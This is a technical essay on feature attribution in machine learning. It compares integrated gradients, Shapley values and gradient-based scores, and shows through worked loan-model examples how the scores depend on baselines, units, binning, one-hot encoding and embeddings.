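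Suppose f = min(x₁ + x₂, 5), with baseline (0, 0) and input (6, 2). Gradient × input gives 0 for both features because the output is flat at the input. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ + x₂ is 8α, which reaches 5 at α = 0.625. Both slopes are 1 before that point and 0 after it, so both averages are 0.625. The scores are 6 × 0.625 = 3.75 and 2 × 0.625 = 1.25, which add up to 5.

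Software approximates the integral with a limited number of points. With four points, at α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the average slope in this example is 0.5 and the scores add up to only 4. With 100 evenly spaced points, they add up to 4.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum with f(x) − f(x′) and adding points if the difference is too large. This check can detect errors in the calculation but not a badly chosen baseline, because the scores add up correctly for every baseline.

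*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. The applicant's score of −0.75 for age means that age accounts for a 0.75 decrease in log-odds from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this especially useful when people use the output as a number, such as an insurance premium, and not just to pick the most likely label.

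Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with f = min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients gives it the whole output of 1 and x₂ nothing. The baseline Shapley value instead switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over both orders. In either order, the first switch changes nothing and the second adds 1, so each feature gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

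They advise choosing a baseline that carries no signal and has a prediction near zero, such as a black image for object recognition. This is hard to apply to the loan model. An input of all zeros has log-odds of zero, but that is a 50% chance of approval, and the input describes a newborn with no income. If the output is the probability of approval, a prediction near zero means an almost certain refusal. Contributions from such a baseline would explain why the applicant was not refused, which is a reasonable question but takes refusal as the starting point.

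### How much the choice of method matters

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that some common axioms leave little freedom in how to score features. They assume that the scores satisfy completeness with a fixed baseline x′, that a feature that never affects the output scores zero, and that the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of each model's scores.

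They split the model into its tangent at some point x₀ and a remainder R that contains the curvature. Each term of the tangent involves only one feature. The other features must score zero for that term, so completeness gives the one feature its whole effect, the slope times xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Adding the terms gives

φᵢ(x, f) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x₀) + φᵢ(x, R)

If x₀ is the input, every method that satisfies the axioms gives gradient × (input − baseline) plus a remainder. Taimeskhanov and Garreau call the first term gradient × input, a name that is accurate when the baseline is zero. For d features with values between 0 and 1, they prove that the remainder's length is at most ½ · L · d · M, where M is the model's greatest curvature and L measures how strongly the method's scores respond to changes in the model.

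For a linear model such as the loan model, M is zero, so all these methods give the same scores once the baseline is fixed. For a strongly curved model, the bound is too loose to be useful. If we smooth the capped model by slightly rounding its corner at 60,000 dollars, the first part is still zero for the applicant who earns 90,000 dollars, so the remainder is the entire 2.40.

Ancona and colleagues tested models between these extremes. They set random groups of features to zero and measured how well the sum of each group's scores matched the resulting change in the output. For a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods gave the same results, and the match was almost perfect for nearly every group size. For Inception V3, a much deeper image network, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the signs of the changes.

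### Turning the multiplication on and off

The *Integrated Gradients* documentation for Captum, a widely used attribution library, describes a setting called multiply_by_inputs, which is on by default and makes the function return contributions. Turning it off removes the factor x − x′, so the function returns average slopes, which again depend on units and don't satisfy completeness. Following Ancona and colleagues, Captum calls the contributions global and the average slopes local, although an average slope over the whole distance from the baseline isn't local in their sense. *Attribution Methods*, from the TruLens library, describes a similar setting, also on by default, that converts scores from "influence space" to "attribution space".

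Captum implements gradient × input as a separate function with no such setting. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists it among the methods that need no baseline. The user doesn't supply one, but the formula still measures from zero. Integrated gradients does take a baseline, and if the user leaves it out, Captum uses zero for every input.

For the loan model, the same function with its default baseline can therefore give four different lists of scores for one applicant:

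| Inputs | Multiplication | Income | Age | Homeowner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | Off | 0.00004 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Original units | On | 2.08 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Z-scored | Off | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Z-scored | On | 0.08 | −0.75 | 0.40 |

Z-scoring moves income from last to first in the ranking when the multiplication is off, and from first to last when it is on. A reader can't tell which ranking they are looking at unless the author states how the inputs were scaled, which baseline the software used and whether it multiplied by the input.

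## Which changes of measurement should leave a score unchanged

A lender can rewrite its model to take ages in months instead of years without changing any decision. Most people would then expect age to receive the same attribution score as before. Affine scale invariance, the axiom mentioned in the previous section, makes this expectation precise for changes of unit and zero point. It doesn't cover replacing dollars with their logarithms, or exact ages with age groups.

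### The axiom

An affine change multiplies a feature by a number c other than zero and adds a number k. From years to months, c is 12 and k is 0. From Celsius to Fahrenheit, c is 1.8 and k is 32. Let T be the conversion that does this to one feature and leaves the others alone, and let A(x, x′, f) be the scores a method gives for input x, baseline x′ and model f. The method satisfies affine scale invariance if, for every such T,

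A(x, x′, f) = A(T(x), T(x′), f ∘ T⁻¹)

The re-expressed model f ∘ T⁻¹ converts the new numbers back to the old ones and then applies f. A day is equally warm in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so temperature should get the same score in both.

Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, give more examples. Advertisers quote prices per thousand or per million views, and basketball statisticians write shooting accuracy as a percentage or a fraction. Some physical quantities, such as the Reynolds number of a fluid, have no standard reference point, so the choice of zero shouldn't affect their scores either.

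Some papers state the axiom with f ∘ T where it should have f ∘ T⁻¹, as Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also make this mistake in their formula, although their explanation in words is correct. The earlier model's output rises by 0.1 per degree Celsius, so an input of 20 °C and a baseline of 10 °C should give a contribution of 1.0. The wrong formula converts the temperatures to Fahrenheit twice and gives 3.24.

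### Why integrated gradients satisfies it

Let u = T(x), u′ = T(x′) and g = f ∘ T⁻¹. For the converted feature,

uᵢ − u′ᵢ = (c·xᵢ + k) − (c·x′ᵢ + k) = c · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

∂g/∂uᵢ = (1/c) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrated gradients multiplies the feature's difference from baseline by its average slope. The conversion T multiplies the difference by c and divides the slope by c, so c cancels, and the offset k has already dropped out of the difference. The average still covers the same cases, because T maps a straight line to a straight line and a point 30% of the way from baseline to input stays 30% of the way along. The other features keep their differences and slopes, so their scores don't change either.

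The baseline Shapley value is calculated without derivatives, by comparing the model's outputs for mixtures that take some features from the input and the rest from the baseline. A conversion changes the numbers that describe each mixture but not the model's output for it, so the score stays the same.

Both arguments depend on converting the baseline along with the input. Suppose the lender switches the loan model to months but leaves the baseline age at 45. The score for age becomes (360 − 45) × 0.05/12 = 1.31, because the applicant is now compared with a child under four. With the correct baseline of 540 months, the score is −0.75, the same as in years.

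| Score | Change of unit | Change of zero point | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Changes | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Standardised gradient | Unchanged | Unchanged | A population |
| Gradient × input | Unchanged | Changes | Nothing, since the baseline is always zero |
| Integrated gradients | Unchanged | Unchanged | A baseline, converted with the input |
| Baseline Shapley value | Unchanged | Unchanged | A baseline, converted with the input |

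The three scores that pass both tests all need a population or a baseline, and some such extra information is unavoidable. In a linear model, changing a feature's unit can turn its slope into any other number of the same sign, and changing its zero point can turn its value into any other number. A score that passed both tests using only the model and the input therefore couldn't depend on the size of the slope or on the feature's value, so it would have almost nothing left to measure.

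Reversing a scale makes c negative. If the lender records age as years until 65, c is −1 and the standardised gradient changes from 0.75 to −0.75. This sign change is reasonable for a slope, since a higher number now means a younger person. The contribution measured from the average age stays at −0.75.

### Dividing a bill

The axiom comes from economics, where the problem is to divide the cost of a shared service among its users. Each user demands some amount, and a function gives the total cost of meeting all the demands. In attribution, the features correspond to the users, their values to the demands, the model to the cost function, and the baseline to zero demand.

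*Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, working paper 1995, journal article 1999) studies cost-sharing methods with two properties. If the total cost is the sum of two costs, each user's share is the sum of their shares of the two, and a user whose demand never affects the cost pays nothing. Friedman and Moulin add further requirements and work out which methods satisfy them.

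Under scale invariance, the shares don't depend on the units used to measure the goods. If one user wants water and another wants electricity, each user's share of the bill must be the same whether the water is measured in litres or gallons. Cost sharing needs the part of the axiom about zero points less, because zero demand is a natural zero.

Under demand monotonicity, a user who demands more never pays less as a result. Friedman and Moulin show that scale invariance and demand monotonicity together characterise the random-order methods. In these methods, users arrive one at a time and each pays the cost they add, averaged over the possible orders with fixed weights. Equal weights give the Shapley–Shubik method, which is the baseline Shapley value with a baseline of zero.

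Average-cost pricing for homogeneous goods requires that every user pay the same price per unit when the cost depends only on the total amount demanded. Together with scale invariance, this requirement characterises Aumann–Shapley pricing, which is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, two users demand 5 units and 1 unit, and the cost is the cube of the total demand, 216. Aumann–Shapley pricing charges both users 36 per unit, so they pay 180 and 36. Under Shapley–Shubik, the user who demands 5 units pays 170, the average of 125 if they arrive first and 215 if they arrive second. The user who demands 1 unit pays 46.

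Friedman and Moulin also prove that no method with the two basic properties can satisfy scale invariance, demand monotonicity and average-cost pricing all at once. Integrated gradients must therefore violate demand monotonicity for some models, and f = min(x₁, x₂) is one. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0.5), integrated gradients gives the whole output of 0.5 to x₂. If x₂ rises to 3, as in the earlier example, its score falls to zero although the output rises to 1. The baseline Shapley value of x₂ rises from ¼ to ½. (Sundararajan and Najmi give baseline Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for this function at (5, 1), but their definition gives ½ each.)

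A lender would struggle to explain such a fall to an applicant who had just increased their savings.

### What average-cost pricing means for a loan

Combined with affine scale invariance, average-cost pricing applies even to features in different units, although no sensible model adds dollars to years directly. Some models, such as logistic regression, depend only on a weighted sum of their features. Affine scale invariance lets us measure each feature from its baseline, in units that make its weight 1, without changing the contributions. The output then depends only on a plain sum, so average-cost pricing requires the contributions to be proportional to wᵢ · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where wᵢ is the original weight.

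From a baseline of zero, the loan applicant's terms are 2.08, 1.50 and 1.00 in log-odds. The probability of approval rises by 0.49, from 0.50 to 0.99, and the two methods divide this rise as follows:

| Method | Income | Age | Homeowner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.107 |
| Baseline Shapley value | 0.215 | 0.163 | 0.112 |

Integrated gradients preserves the proportions of the log-odds contributions exactly. The baseline Shapley value nearly preserves them, but gives the smaller terms a slightly larger share. For this applicant, the choice between the axioms makes little difference.

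### Uniqueness claims that needed repair

Sundararajan and Najmi used the economists' results to argue that the baseline Shapley value and integrated gradients are each the only method with a certain set of properties. Both sets include affine scale invariance, linearity, symmetry between interchangeable features and a score of zero for features the model ignores. Adding demand monotonicity is supposed to leave only the baseline Shapley value, and adding average-cost pricing, which they call proportionality, is supposed to leave only integrated gradients.

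Their proof turns any attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems. Affine scale invariance lets them move every baseline value to zero and reverse any feature that would otherwise be negative. They then write the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease. By linearity, the model's scores are the first function's scores minus the second's.

Lundstrom and colleagues found a gap in applying cost-sharing results to feature attribution. Economists consider only methods that never give a user a negative share, but attribution scores can be negative, and the axioms don't impose an equivalent restriction. For a model with one feature, the rule "score = f(x′) − f(x)" satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance, but it has the wrong sign and can't be the difference between two valid cost shares.

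That rule violates completeness, but they also give a counterexample that satisfies it and disproves a related claim from 2020. The claim was that only averages over direct routes satisfy completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance and the rule that ignored features score zero. The counterexample uses f = x₁·x₂², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Its indirect route goes once around the square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then along the diagonal to (1, 1). Adding up each feature's effects along this route gives −2/3 for x₁ and 5/3 for x₂. The scores sum to 1, as completeness requires, and the method satisfies the other three requirements. But x₁ gets a negative score although raising it never lowers the output.

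The fix is an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the output, no feature may score below zero. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* proves that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies this axiom together with completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance and proportionality, for smooth models and for many common neural networks. The paper also acknowledges that proportionality looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining a model. The proof is therefore a reason to use integrated gradients only for someone who already wants proportionality.

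### A check on house prices

In *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024) checked the invariance on real data. A Gaussian process predicts from the similarity between a new case and past ones, and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. They trained one to predict house values in New Taipei City from six features, then computed integrated gradients for a house outside the training data, with the average house as the baseline. The scores were identical for normalised and raw inputs. In both cases, the house's above-average distance from a subway station lowered its predicted value.

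This result follows algebraically for a re-expressed model, so the test mainly confirms that the software converts everything correctly. Training on normalised data could still have changed the model, as Butler and colleagues note. Their type of Gaussian process is less susceptible to this than most models because it has a separate length scale for each feature. If a feature's values become ten times larger, making its length scale ten times larger gives exactly the same predictions.

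### Recodings that bend the scale

Affine changes keep equal steps equal. Many other recodings lose no information but stretch some parts of the scale more than others.

A square plot of land costs f = x₁·x₂², where x₁ is the price per square metre and x₂ is the length of a side. We choose units that put the baseline at (0, 0) and the plot at (1, 1). Along the straight line between them, both features equal α, which runs from 0 to 1. The slope for x₁ is α², which averages 1/3, so integrated gradients gives 1/3 to the price and 2/3 to the side. If we record the plot's area, u = x₂², instead of its side, the model becomes f = x₁·u and each feature gets 1/2. The plot and its cost are the same, but the two straight lines pass through different intermediate plots, because a plot with half the side length has only a quarter of the area.

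The baseline Shapley value is (1/2, 1/2) both times, because it uses only the start and end values of each feature. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* treats such equal splits as naive. In its example, one factor is raised to the power of 100 and another to the power of 1, and integrated gradients credits the first with 100/101 of the output. But the exponent can depend on how a feature is recorded. If someone records the plot's size as v, the fiftieth root of its side, the cost is x₁·v¹⁰⁰ and size gets 100/101 of the credit.

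Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods agree for every baseline and input exactly when the model is a sum of terms that are each either a function of one feature or a product in which no feature has a power above 1. The land model has this form when it uses area but not when it uses the side.

In *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) adopt the principle that smooth one-to-one recodings should leave a score unchanged. They prove that this holds for a version of the Shapley value that averages over the unknown features given the known ones, provided the model is re-expressed in the new coding and not retrained.

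The guarantee covers only recodings of one feature at a time. Suppose a model takes income and debt as inputs and outputs the debt. The applicant earns 100,000 dollars and the baseline income is 50,000, but debt is 10,000 in both cases. Income and debt both score zero. If the lender replaces debt with the debt-to-income ratio, the same output becomes income × ratio. Income now scores +7,500 and the ratio −7,500 with either method, because raising income at a fixed ratio raises debt.

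### Dollars or log-dollars

Analysts often use the logarithm of income, because a raise of 10,000 dollars means more to someone who earns 20,000 than to someone who earns 200,000. Switching to logarithms changes most of the scores:

- The raw gradient with respect to the natural logarithm of income is income × ∂f/∂income, which is the gradient × input score in dollars.
- The standardised gradient changes too. In the loan model it is 0.80 for everyone when income is in dollars. If incomes follow a log-normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, their logarithms have a standard deviation of about 0.385, and an applicant who earns 90,000 dollars gets 3.6 × 0.385 = 1.39.
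- Integrated gradients gives the loan model the same scores in dollars and log-dollars, provided the baseline income isn't zero, which has no logarithm. The features' effects on the log-odds simply add up, so each feature gets its own effect on any scale.

Integrated gradients can change when features interact. Suppose a model predicts a person's yearly savings as income times savings rate. The baseline is an income of $20,000 and a savings rate of zero. The person earns $80,000 and saves 10%, so the model predicts savings of $8,000.

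| Income recorded in | Integrated gradients: income, rate | Baseline Shapley value: income, rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 3,000 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 5,000 |
| Log-dollars | 3,672 and 4,328 | 3,000 and 5,000 |

The argument for requiring invariance is that both versions of the model receive the same information and make the same prediction for everybody. Developers often choose the scale for convenience during training, and a developer who dislikes one set of scores could switch scales to get the other.

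The argument against requiring a score to stay the same when a feature's scale changes is that the scale can carry meaning the score ought to use. Integrated gradients assumes that features change gradually and together, so its scores depend on which income counts as halfway between 20,000 and 80,000 dollars. The midpoint is 50,000 on the dollar scale and 40,000 on the log scale. Proportionality also needs a fixed scale. If a model depends only on the sum of salary and rent received, it seems fair to credit each in proportion to its dollars, but the logarithms of two incomes don't add up to the logarithm of their total. The baseline Shapley value avoids choosing a halfway point by switching each feature from its baseline value to its actual value in one step, but Sundararajan and Najmi note that the resulting mixtures of baseline and actual values can be unrealistic inputs.

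The dollar scale is easy to defend when all the features are amounts of money. But few people could say why one halfway point is right for income and a savings rate, so a user of integrated gradients should at least compute the scores on both scales. In this example the order of the two features stays the same, but income's share rises from 38% to 46%.

### Binning changes the question

Invariance axioms don't apply when ages are grouped into bins. Binning discards the exact ages, so no re-expressed model could make the original predictions from the binned data.

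Suppose the lender replaces every age under 50 with 38, the median of that group, before computing the scores. The 30-year-old applicant and the baseline age of 45 both become 38, so the contribution of age goes from −0.75 to zero. The applicant's log-odds rise from 4.58 to 4.98, and the lender still approves the loan.

The earlier experiment, in which binning moved one person's age from first to fifth place, was part of a larger study by Hwang and colleagues. They used two sets of 2018 census survey data from Virginia. One has 46,144 people and eight features for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the other has 25,524 people and 16 features for predicting whether they have public health insurance. Their classifier was XGBoost, a collection of decision trees.

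In other experiments, Hwang and colleagues retrained the classifier on the binned ages, so these results mix changes in the explanation with changes in the model. Age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking for some people. A shift this large is possible with eight features because each categorical feature takes up several columns. Where age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places.

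They then looked for bin edges that would make age seem as unimportant as possible, while requiring the scores to add up to the original decision at least as often as with equal-width bins. With two bins on the income data, the scores added up to the original decision for 88.6% of people, so about one explanation in nine contradicted the decision. With seven bins on the insurance data, the scores added up for 97.4%.

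Merging categories had a similar effect that was harder to notice. When Hwang and colleagues put White and Black people in one category and everyone else in another, the importance of race in the insurance data fell almost to zero, but the scores still added up to the original decision for 98% of people. The researchers suspect that being White is a strong signal by itself and that merging the categories dilutes it.

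Averages can hide information in the same way. In an example from Sun and Sundararajan, an advertiser buys clicks from search pages at 1 dollar each and from other websites at 1 cent each. Both prices double, while the number of clicks from other websites grows from 100 to 10,000. Total spending rises by 299 dollars. With the two prices as separate features, higher prices account for about 150 dollars of the increase. With a single average price per click, price gets a contribution of about −2,400 dollars, because the average has fallen now that most clicks are cheap.

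An auditor who receives only the processed data can't detect any of this, so Hwang and colleagues want audits to cover data preparation as well. The auditor's request should depend on whether the lender's live system groups ages before predicting. If it does, the grouping is part of the model, and a score of zero for two people in the same bin is correct. If it uses exact ages, scores computed from binned ages explain a model that the lender doesn't use.

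## Binary, categorical and mixed-type inputs

Grouping ages into bins turns a number into a category, but many inputs are categories to begin with, such as whether an applicant owns a home and whether they are employed, self-employed or retired. Slopes per standard deviation and slopes times values both start from a derivative, which describes the effect of a small change, and these inputs can't change by small amounts.

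### Flags: differences instead of slopes

The homeowner flag is always 0 or 1, so the lender's data contain no information about how the output should behave in between. The natural score for a flag is the difference in output between its two values, with the other features held fixed:

f(1, other features) − f(0, other features)

In the loan model this is 1.0, the same as the slope, because the model is linear. Now write h for the flag and replace the term 1.0 · h with

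h + 3h(1 − h)

The added part is zero at both h = 0 and h = 1, so every real applicant gets the same prediction as before. But the derivative is now 1 + 3(1 − 2h), which is 4 for someone who doesn't own a home and −2 for someone who does. The applicant is a homeowner, so the derivative makes home ownership look harmful, even though it still adds 1.0 to the log-odds. Changing the 3 can give the derivative any value, and data on real applicants would not reveal the change.

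Contributions can go wrong in the same way. Homeownership contributes 0.40 to a homeowner's score in the original model when measured from the population mean of 0.6. In the altered model, the output at h = 0.6 is 1.32, so the contribution is 1 − 1.32 = −0.32. The lender can avoid this by using real people as baselines and averaging the resulting contributions. The contribution is 0 when measured from the 60% who own homes and 1.0 when measured from the 40% who don't, so the average is 0.40 in both models.

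Even when a binary flag's baseline is 0 or 1, integrated gradients can depend on how the model behaves at fractional values of the flag, because its straight-line path passes through them. Suppose f = x · [h + 3h(1 − h)], where h is a binary flag, and both x and h go from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes 1 to x and 0 to h. For the simpler function x · h, which gives the same output for every real applicant, it attributes ½ to each. The baseline Shapley value is ½ each for both functions, since it uses only h = 0 and h = 1.

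In *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) recommend using differences for continuous features too. The user picks a step, such as 5,000 dollars, and compares the predictions before and after it. This difference is exact for that step, unlike a slope extended over the same distance. It doesn't show how the prediction changes within the step, so they add a measure of how closely the model follows a straight line between the two points. They also warn that a large step can produce an input unlike any in the training data.

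### Two standard deviations

Analysts often z-score the numeric features and leave the binary flags unscaled. For the loan model, this gives scores of 0.80 for income, 0.75 for age and 1.0 for homeownership, which now ranks first. If the analyst also z-scores homeownership, its score drops to 0.49 and it ranks last.

Switching a binary flag from 0 to 1 changes it by more than one standard deviation. If a share p of people have the value 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 for an evenly split flag. Switching that flag therefore covers two standard deviations, while a one-unit change in a z-scored numeric feature covers only one.

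Gelman recommends dividing numeric inputs by two standard deviations and leaving binary inputs as they are. A numeric input then has a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as an evenly split binary input. Its coefficient compares someone one standard deviation below the mean with someone one standard deviation above it. The loan scores become 1.6 for income, 1.5 for age and 1.0 for homeownership.

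Gelman's main example is a regression on 989 people from a 1992 American election survey. It predicts party identification on a scale from 1, a strong Democrat, to 7, a strong Republican. Some of the coefficients are:

| Input | Two standard deviations | Coefficient as coded | Coefficient after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American (0 or 1) | left unscaled | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| Parents' party (2 to 6) | 3.4 | 0.49 | 1.66 |
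| Ideology (1 to 7) | 2.9 | 0.20 | 1.84 |
| Income (1 to 5) | 2.2 | −0.43 | 0.41 |
| Income × ideology | – | 0.15 | 0.94 |

Race seems to matter twice as much as the parents' party when the inputs are left as coded, but after rescaling, the coefficient for the parents' party is 1.7 times the one for race.

The coefficient for income changes sign, which division alone can't cause. Gelman also subtracts each input's mean, which changes the coefficient because income and ideology interact. The slope for income is −0.43 + 0.15 × ideology, so −0.43 is the slope at an ideology of 0, a value that doesn't exist on this scale. At the midpoint of 4, the slope is +0.17.

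The rule works less well for flags that mostly take one value. If 90% of people have one value and 10% the other, two standard deviations come to 0.6, so a full switch in the unscaled flag is a longer step than the numeric inputs get. Gelman suggests that the 0.6 step may be reasonable, since a full switch could overstate how much a rare characteristic matters in the regression. Software that applies the rule, documented by Gelman and Su in *standardize {arm}*, lets users either leave flags unscaled or divide them by two standard deviations as well.

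The choice matters a great deal for rarer flags. Suppose 1% of applicants have been bankrupt, and bankruptcy lowers the log-odds by 4. Two standard deviations of this flag are about 0.2, so the scaled score is −0.8. That is a fair summary for a regulator who wants to know what separates applicants in general, but an explanation given to an applicant who has been bankrupt needs to report the full −4.

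The same scaling can also be useful before training. In *A Weakly Informative Default Prior Distribution for Logistic and Other Regression Models*, Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) scale every numeric input to a standard deviation of 0.5, then fit the model with a prior that pulls coefficients towards zero. As with the penalties discussed earlier, the strength of that pull depends on each input's units, so numeric inputs need a scale comparable to that of the flags.

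### One-hot columns and their sums

Most models accept only numbers, so analysts usually turn a category into several flags. One-hot encoding uses one 0-or-1 column per category, and exactly one of the columns is 1 for each person. Suppose the lender adds employment type to the loan model, and a new applicant is self-employed:

| Column | Share of population | Weight | Applicant's value | Gradient × input | Contribution from the mean |
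|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.72 |
| Self-employed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Retired | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Sum | 1.0 | – | 1 | 0.50 | −0.40 |

Gradient × input assigns zero attribution to the absent categories. With the population mean as the baseline, they receive nonzero attributions too, because the applicant's 0 in the employed column, for example, is below the mean of 0.6. A reader who looks only at the self-employed column would conclude that self-employment helped, but the attributions across all the employment columns add up to a negative number.

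In a linear model, the sum is the weight of the applicant's category minus the average weight in the population, 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. The separate columns' contributions have no fixed meaning, because the weights are partly arbitrary. Since exactly one column is 1, the lender can subtract 0.5 from all three weights and add it to the intercept without changing any prediction. The contributions from the mean become −0.42, 0 and +0.02. They still sum to −0.40 because the applicant's values and the population shares each add up to 1, so the change cancels. But gradient × input falls from 0.50 to 0. Many analysts routinely make this kind of change by dropping one column and treating its category as the reference.

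The average weight depends on how the lender defines the categories, which is why merging racial groups could hide the importance of race in the earlier example.

To score a whole categorical input across a population, Gelman replaces its columns with one numeric input whose values are the category effects. In a model of which New York apartments have rodents, the four ethnicity effects are 0.51, 0.36, −0.17 and −0.56, and their estimated standard deviation is 0.65. Ethnicity's score is two standard deviations, or 1.30, compared with 1.47 for the number of defects in the apartment and 0.37 for poverty.

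### When the sum is not enough

In a model with interactions, the scores of a category's columns may not add up to the score of the category itself. Suppose the baseline person is employed and the applicant is self-employed. Let a and b be the employed and self-employed columns, and let x be another feature that is 0 for the baseline and 1 for the applicant. The models x · b and x · b · (1 − a) agree for every real person, because nobody has a 1 in both columns. When the columns are switched separately, the baseline Shapley value gives employment type a total of ½ in the first model and ⅔ in the second, where all three switches are necessary and each comes last in a third of the orders. Integrated gradients gives the same totals.

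The differences come from impossible inputs, in which a person is both employed and self-employed, or neither. Switching a and b together avoids these inputs and gives employment type an attribution of ½ in both models.

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding up the Shapley values of one-hot columns a "common misconception". It recommends the Owen value, which first treats each group of columns as one unit and then divides the group's score among its columns. Amoukou and colleagues tested how much this matters using a random forest trained on US census data with four categorical features. They compared the sums with scores for each categorical feature as a whole on 5,000 people, and the order of the features changed in 10% of cases. Across all 5,000 people, education went from important to unimportant.

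The same choice arises for numeric columns that describe one thing. In *Why Groups Matter*, Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) consider a lender that counts a borrower's late payments in two columns, one for those under three months late and one for those over. The lender could instead record the total and the number over three months. In their example, the baseline Shapley values sum to about ½ for the first pair of columns and ⅔ for the second. The integrated gradients sum is the same for both pairs, about 0.8. Chen and colleagues prove that any invertible linear transformation of a group's columns leaves this sum unchanged, provided the baseline is transformed in the same way.

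They nevertheless prefer group Shapley values, because a group's total can otherwise fall when the borrower's record gets worse. In a model trained on public credit data, they changed one payment from 30–59 days late to 60–89 days late. The total for late payments fell under both integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value, but not under the Owen value. However, switching whole groups requires someone to decide which columns belong together.

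### Embeddings

Language models, and some models for tabular data, represent each word or category by an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Each number usually has no meaning by itself, so users want one score per word or category. Two common choices are the norm of the gradient with respect to the embedding, and the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which is gradient × input summed over the embedding's entries.

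Let e be the embedding and g the gradient of the output with respect to it. An engineer could replace every embedding with e′ = Ae, where A is an invertible matrix, and adjust the next layer to undo the change. A small change de in the old coordinates becomes A de in the new ones and must have the same effect on the output:

g · de = g′ · (A de) for every de

so g = Aᵀg′, and therefore g′ = A⁻ᵀg. The dot product stays the same:

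g′ · e′ = (A⁻ᵀg)ᵀ(Ae) = gᵀA⁻¹Ae = g · e

The gradient's length generally changes. Suppose one word has gradient (3, 0) and embedding (1, 5), and another has gradient (0, 2) and embedding (4, 2). The gradient lengths are 3 and 2, and the dot products are 3 and 4. If A multiplies the first coordinate of each embedding by 10, the first gradient shrinks to (0.3, 0) and the second stays the same. The lengths now rank the words in the opposite order, while the dot products are still 3 and 4. Only a rotation or reflection is sure to preserve every length.

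The dot product is also the gradient × input score of the word's one-hot column. An embedding layer multiplies the one-hot columns by a table of embeddings, so the slope for word k's column is g · eₖ. Absent words score zero, but their slopes are still useful because g · (eₖ − e) estimates how the output would change if word k replaced the present word. Replacing a word is a large step, so running the model with the new word is safer than relying on this estimate.

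Adding a constant vector to every embedding changes the dot product, because the implied baseline is the zero vector, which may not represent any word or the absence of one. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested candidate baselines for LayoutLMv3, a model that reads scanned documents. They replaced random parts of the input with each candidate and kept the one that reduced accuracy least, reasoning that a larger drop probably came from unfamiliar inputs and not just from the missing information. They chose the model's mask token for words, the zero vector for positions on the page, and the average image for images. The rule is sensible, but it could also favour a candidate that fails to remove all the information.

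### Pictures, text and table columns in one model

Suppose a lender's model reads a photograph of the property, a letter from the applicant and the applicant's income. With contributions for every pixel and word, there are several ways to score the photograph as a whole:

| Group | Number of inputs | Sum | Mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 10,000 pixels | 2.0 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
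| Letter | 100 words | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Income | 1 number | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The photograph ranks first if each input's scores are summed, income if they are averaged, and the letter if only the largest score is used. Only the sums preserve completeness, because they add up to the 3.8 by which the prediction exceeds the baseline prediction.

Group size also acts as a scale. If the lender splits each pixel into four and the model averages the four, the sum of the photograph's attributions stays at 2.0, but their mean and maximum fall to a quarter and the length of the photograph's gradient halves. Means and maxima therefore depend on the camera's resolution, much as raw gradients depend on the unit of income.

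Sums have a different weakness, since positive and negative scores cancel. A photograph with strong evidence for and against the prediction can get the same total as one with no effect on the output. Adding absolute values prevents this but accumulates noise. If each of 10,000 pixel scores has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.001, the errors alone give a photograph with no effect an absolute sum of about 8, but typically shift its ordinary sum by only about 0.1.

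Badger (2022), in *Small Language Models for Tabular Data*, turns each table entry into a string of one-hot characters and scores every character by its absolute gradient × input and by the change in output when a special character replaces it. Badger finds that the two scores usually differ, divides each by its largest value, and averages them. Each column then gets the highest score among its characters. Averaging over the characters instead gave similar results on two test tasks.

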